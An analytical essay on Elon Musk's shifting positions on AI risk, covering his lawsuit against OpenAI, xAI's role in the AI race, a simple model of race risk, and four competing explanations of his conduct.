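Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. He said OpenAI's leaders had taken about $38 million from him for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched them. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board refused. He told Rogan the rainforest story two weeks later.

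The case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, with Musk as the first witness. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he presented himself as a leading advocate for AI safety and OpenAI as consumed by profit. OpenAI responded that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it.

OpenAI's emails from 2017 considerably support its answer. Its leaders had concluded that a charity couldn't raise enough money for the computers they needed, and Musk discussed a for-profit company with them. According to OpenAI, he wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive job. That September, Sutskever wrote to him, for himself and co-founder Greg Brockman, that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied that he had had enough, and that they should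 either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Early in 2018 he backed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it. OpenAI's leaders refused, and he left the board that February.

Both sides' descriptions of Musk could be true. Someone who is frightened of AI and trusts nobody else with it has a reason to seek control. But the founders had created OpenAI partly so that no one person would control AI, and Sutskever objected to Musk's terms on those grounds in his email.

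The Hungarian newspaper Népszava wrote in July that the Oakland trial had again not addressed the central issue in the dispute. It also quoted Musk's comparison to a museum that never receives the takings from its own Picasso exhibition. Even a ruling on every claim would not have settled whether Musk's fear of AI was sincere, because his claims concerned what the founders had promised one another and who got the money.

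### The argument for taking part

Musk has never set out his reasoning for Rogan in full. Put together from his remarks, it has four premises:

1. Nobody can stop AI, and people outside the industry can do little to slow it.
2. A company that builds AI can influence how it turns out.
3. Adding a more careful company makes a good outcome likelier, even after counting its effect on the others.
4. xAI is that more careful company.

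**Nobody can stop it.** The failure of the 2023 letter and the amount of money involved support this premise. But the letter was a voluntary request, and its failure doesn't show that governments couldn't compel companies to stop. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips that advanced AI depends on, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Since October 2022 the United States has used this dependence to restrict China's supply of chips. If governments agreed, they could use it to slow AI development everywhere. Agreement would be hard to reach, though, and Musk has good reason to doubt that it will happen.

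Believing that others will go ahead anyway also helps make it true. If ten companies each conclude that the other nine will go ahead, all ten do, and each can point to the rest as proof. When Musk entered the field in 2023, he gave OpenAI and Google one more competitor to cite.

Musk told Rogan that a spectator can't really influence AI. That is too strong, since legislators, safety researchers and chip suppliers all have some influence without building models. But a builder does have some advantages over an outsider, because it can show that a safety method works in a real product and other companies are more willing to talk to it.

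xAI's influence depends partly on how good its models are. In March 2026 the forecaster Peter Wildeford ranked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI roughly level, with xAI and Meta about seven months behind. Musk replied that xAI would "catch up this year" (Teslarati, 2026). The same month he said he was rebuilding the company, which SpaceX had bought in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, describes a gradual exodus of staff. The Standard later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since the purchase.

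In September 2025 Musk wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". By July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026), he had conceded, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," and called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI".

Musk did have a great deal of influence over Anthropic by then, because SpaceX leased it computing power. The Star-Telegram (2026) reports that Anthropic was using more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, for which it reportedly paid SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. When an X user suggested that Musk could "kill" Anthropic by cutting it off, he answered that he would never do that in a way that hurt it badly. The lease gave the leading AI company the means to go faster. If Musk wanted above all to influence that company's safety, he could have made outside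 testing a condition of the lease, but he isn't known to have done so.

**A careful entrant helps.** Another competitor can make everyone hurry, so a careful company might do harm merely by joining. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *r* if a rival leads and xAI doesn't exist, and *m* if xAI leads. Let *p* be the chance that xAI does lead, and let *s* be the risk that its competition adds to its rivals' work. xAI's entry lowers the total risk only if

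p × (r − m) > (1 − p) × s.

The left side is the benefit if the safer company wins, and the right side is the harm from a faster race if it loses. If *r* is 20 percent and *m* is 10 percent, a company with an even chance of leading does good on balance unless it adds more than 10 percentage points to its rivals' risk. With one chance in ten of leading, it does more harm than good if it adds more than about 1.1 points. So a company in third or fourth place needs to be nearly certain that it isn't speeding up the race.

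These figures are invented, and *s* could be negative. Musk believes that a truthful Grok will embarrass other companies into improving, and if he is right, xAI could lower the risk without ever leading the field. But a 2013 mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gives some support to the opposite worry, that another competitor makes the race more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams could raise the danger, especially when taking risks helped a team more than skill did.

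The history of Musk's own projects is also discouraging. He helped found OpenAI because he thought Google was careless. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out the company's own products. By then, several OpenAI researchers had left to found Anthropic, which also promised to build AI more safely, and Musk later founded xAI. The investor Charlie Garcia writes in his newsletter that Musk tried to stop AI three times and "each attempt made it faster" (Garcia (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*). That overstates Musk's influence, since ChatGPT would have had imitators in any case, but each new laboratory did attract money and talent that might not otherwise have gone into the race.

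Little supports the premise that xAI is the careful company. Outside graders have rated its safety work well below Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Grok's failures were among the industry's most public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk's ideas about giving AI good goals are "confused at best". He also inferred from the interview that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs that follow are conscious and intelligent.

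Mowshowitz is a severe critic of Musk and calls him an unreliable narrator, so his reading may be uncharitable, but it does point to a real ambiguity. Musk often says that he wants to preserve consciousness, and he told Rogan in February 2025 that "the light of consciousness" should reach Mars. A conscious AI that outlived humanity would satisfy that aim as he worded it. A builder who would accept that outcome isn't safer for people alive today, however skilled an engineer he is.

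So Musk's first premise is partly right, his second is right to a modest degree, and the last two are doubtful. He could repair the argument by making xAI measurably safer than its rivals, which wouldn't require xAI to lead the field.

### What he said in 2026

On 23 July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that superintelligent AI was now inevitable and that there was no point in trying to stop or slow it, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). He said people might as well enjoy the ride. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and, as Garcia reports, thought humans would probably no longer be in control within ten years.

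Minton Beddoes also raised the idea of a button that would stop AI. Népszava reports that Musk thought people should probably not press it even if it existed, and that he didn't withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

Musk told Rogan he had joined in building AI because he couldn't slow it from outside. A button that worked for everyone would solve that problem, because no rival could carry on in secret and nobody would lose ground by being careful. If he still wouldn't press it, he is building AI partly because he wants it to go ahead for its own sake, not only because he thinks it is inevitable.

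He might defend that view by pointing to the possible benefits. In the same interview he predicted an "age of abundance" within ten years, in which everyone has what they need and money no longer matters. Someone who thinks that outcome is at least 80 percent likely could refuse to give it up forever and still accept a delay. A ten-year delay that cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 would save 800 million lives on average at today's population, and everyone alive when the abundance came would still benefit. The best argument for hurrying is that AI might have cured some of the people who would die during the delay.

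Musk then proposed measures that would slow AI a little. He suggested regular calls between the companies and said rival laboratories should review each other's most advanced models before release. A review is useful only if a bad result can delay a release. If he thinks companies would accept such delays, he can't also think slowing AI is impossible.

Whether calls and reviews would work depends on what each company wants. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both go slowly, 1 if both race, and 0 if it goes slowly while the other races. If racing alone is worth 2, each prefers to go slowly once it trusts the other to do the same, and regular contact could build that trust. If racing alone is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and talking won't help unless somebody can punish cheating. Musk's warnings imply the first case, because racing to a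 catastrophe benefits nobody, but his competitors' investors may believe they are in the second.

Reviews could also backfire. In the model that Armstrong and his colleagues built, the danger rose when teams knew more about each other's abilities, because a team that learned it was slightly behind had more reason to cut corners. The model doesn't include agreements between teams, so it doesn't rule out Musk's proposal, but it suggests that companies should share safety test results before performance details. American competition law also limits what rivals may agree about their products, so a government might have to approve the scheme.

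Musk was still expanding his AI business in August. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code with AI, for $60 billion. In Semafor's view, Musk had nearly caught up with the leaders in 2025, then lost focus, and only later realized that his models needed a product like Cursor to be useful.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to accept evaluators. Musk posted, "Dario is right."

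Seven weeks earlier he had said there was no point in trying to slow AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant in July that nobody could stop AI and in September that companies could still manage its speed. His three words in September are too few to show which, and they didn't commit xAI to anything.

That autumn, on a new podcast called *The Builders*, Musk repeated what he had told Rogan about AI and the national debt and added that his own attempt to cut government spending had failed, according to The News International's *Elon Musk discusses AI, robots, and a million-times-larger economy in new podcast*. Anyone who believes that only AI and robots can deal with the debt will expect a long pause in AI development to lead to national bankruptcy, a risk that Musk and Rogan did not discuss in 2018.

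In an interview with the magazine *Tablet* on 1 December, he returned to the values that companies build into AI. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should try to "imbue AI" with American values such as freedom of thought. The Romanian site Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he wanted humanity and AI to develop together. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that he would be content with a future with only conscious machines.

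Musk doesn't seem to have returned to Rogan's show in 2026. That October, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning'* (2026) revisited his forecast about office work from their conversation a year earlier.

### Four explanations

Musk says that his concern stayed the same and his tactics changed. His call at Bletchley for a referee, his support for SB 1047 and his proposal that companies review each other's models fit this account, since all three resemble what he wanted in 2018. xAI's conduct fits it poorly, because xAI put less of its effort into safety than its rivals did, and one would expect a laboratory built to make AI safer to put in more.

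Commercial interest explains the conduct better. The pause letter would have held back Musk's competitors, the lawsuit threatened the largest of them, and he tried to buy that company while suing it. SpaceX's filing to sell shares to the public showed that xAI and X had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to The Standard, so they were spending about three dollars for every dollar they took in. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's rent would come to $15 billion a year. By the summer of 2026, Musk therefore stood to gain from the growth of the whole industry, not only of Grok. This may be part of the reason he wouldn't press the stop button.

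But money can't explain why Musk began warning about AI. He called it a demon in 2014, nine years before he had a chatbot to sell. His early warnings also don't fit some critics' theory that executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, because in 2014 the products belonged to Google.

Between 2018 and 2025 Musk became a prominent supporter of the American right, and he came to describe the danger from AI largely in terms of "woke" values. This political change affected which AI he thought dangerous, but it doesn't explain why he builds AI, since he had already co-founded OpenAI in 2015. It also doesn't explain why he backed SB 1047, a bill sponsored by a San Francisco Democrat, six weeks after endorsing Donald Trump for president.

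Musk was already fatalistic in the first conversation, where he called his efforts to slow AI "futile," according to the Singju Post's transcript. His line about brain implants, "If you can't beat it, join it," also describes the founding of xAI. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Fatalism explains his cheerfulness about a danger he rates so highly, but it doesn't explain why he kept signing letters and backing laws.

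The most plausible account combines the first two explanations. Musk's fear seems real and old, but since at least 2017 he has thought that the answer was for him to be in charge, and his businesses now profit from the thing he fears. Some kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Messages from early 2023 showing that he planned xAI around safety | The same concern with new tactics |
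| Messages from early 2023 about catching OpenAI during a pause | Commercial interest |
| Support for a safety rule when one party proposes it and opposition when the other does | Political change |
| An end to all proposals for oversight, even cheap ones | Fatalism |

If Musk wanted only to catch up, he should favor a pause whenever xAI is behind and oppose one whenever it leads. He favored one in March 2023, when xAI had not yet built anything. In July 2026 he admitted that xAI was behind again, but he said people shouldn't stop AI, which counts against the simplest commercial explanation. By then, however, he was also renting computers to the leader. xAI has never had a clear lead over its rivals, so Musk has never had to decide whether to hold back a model that was ahead of everyone else's.
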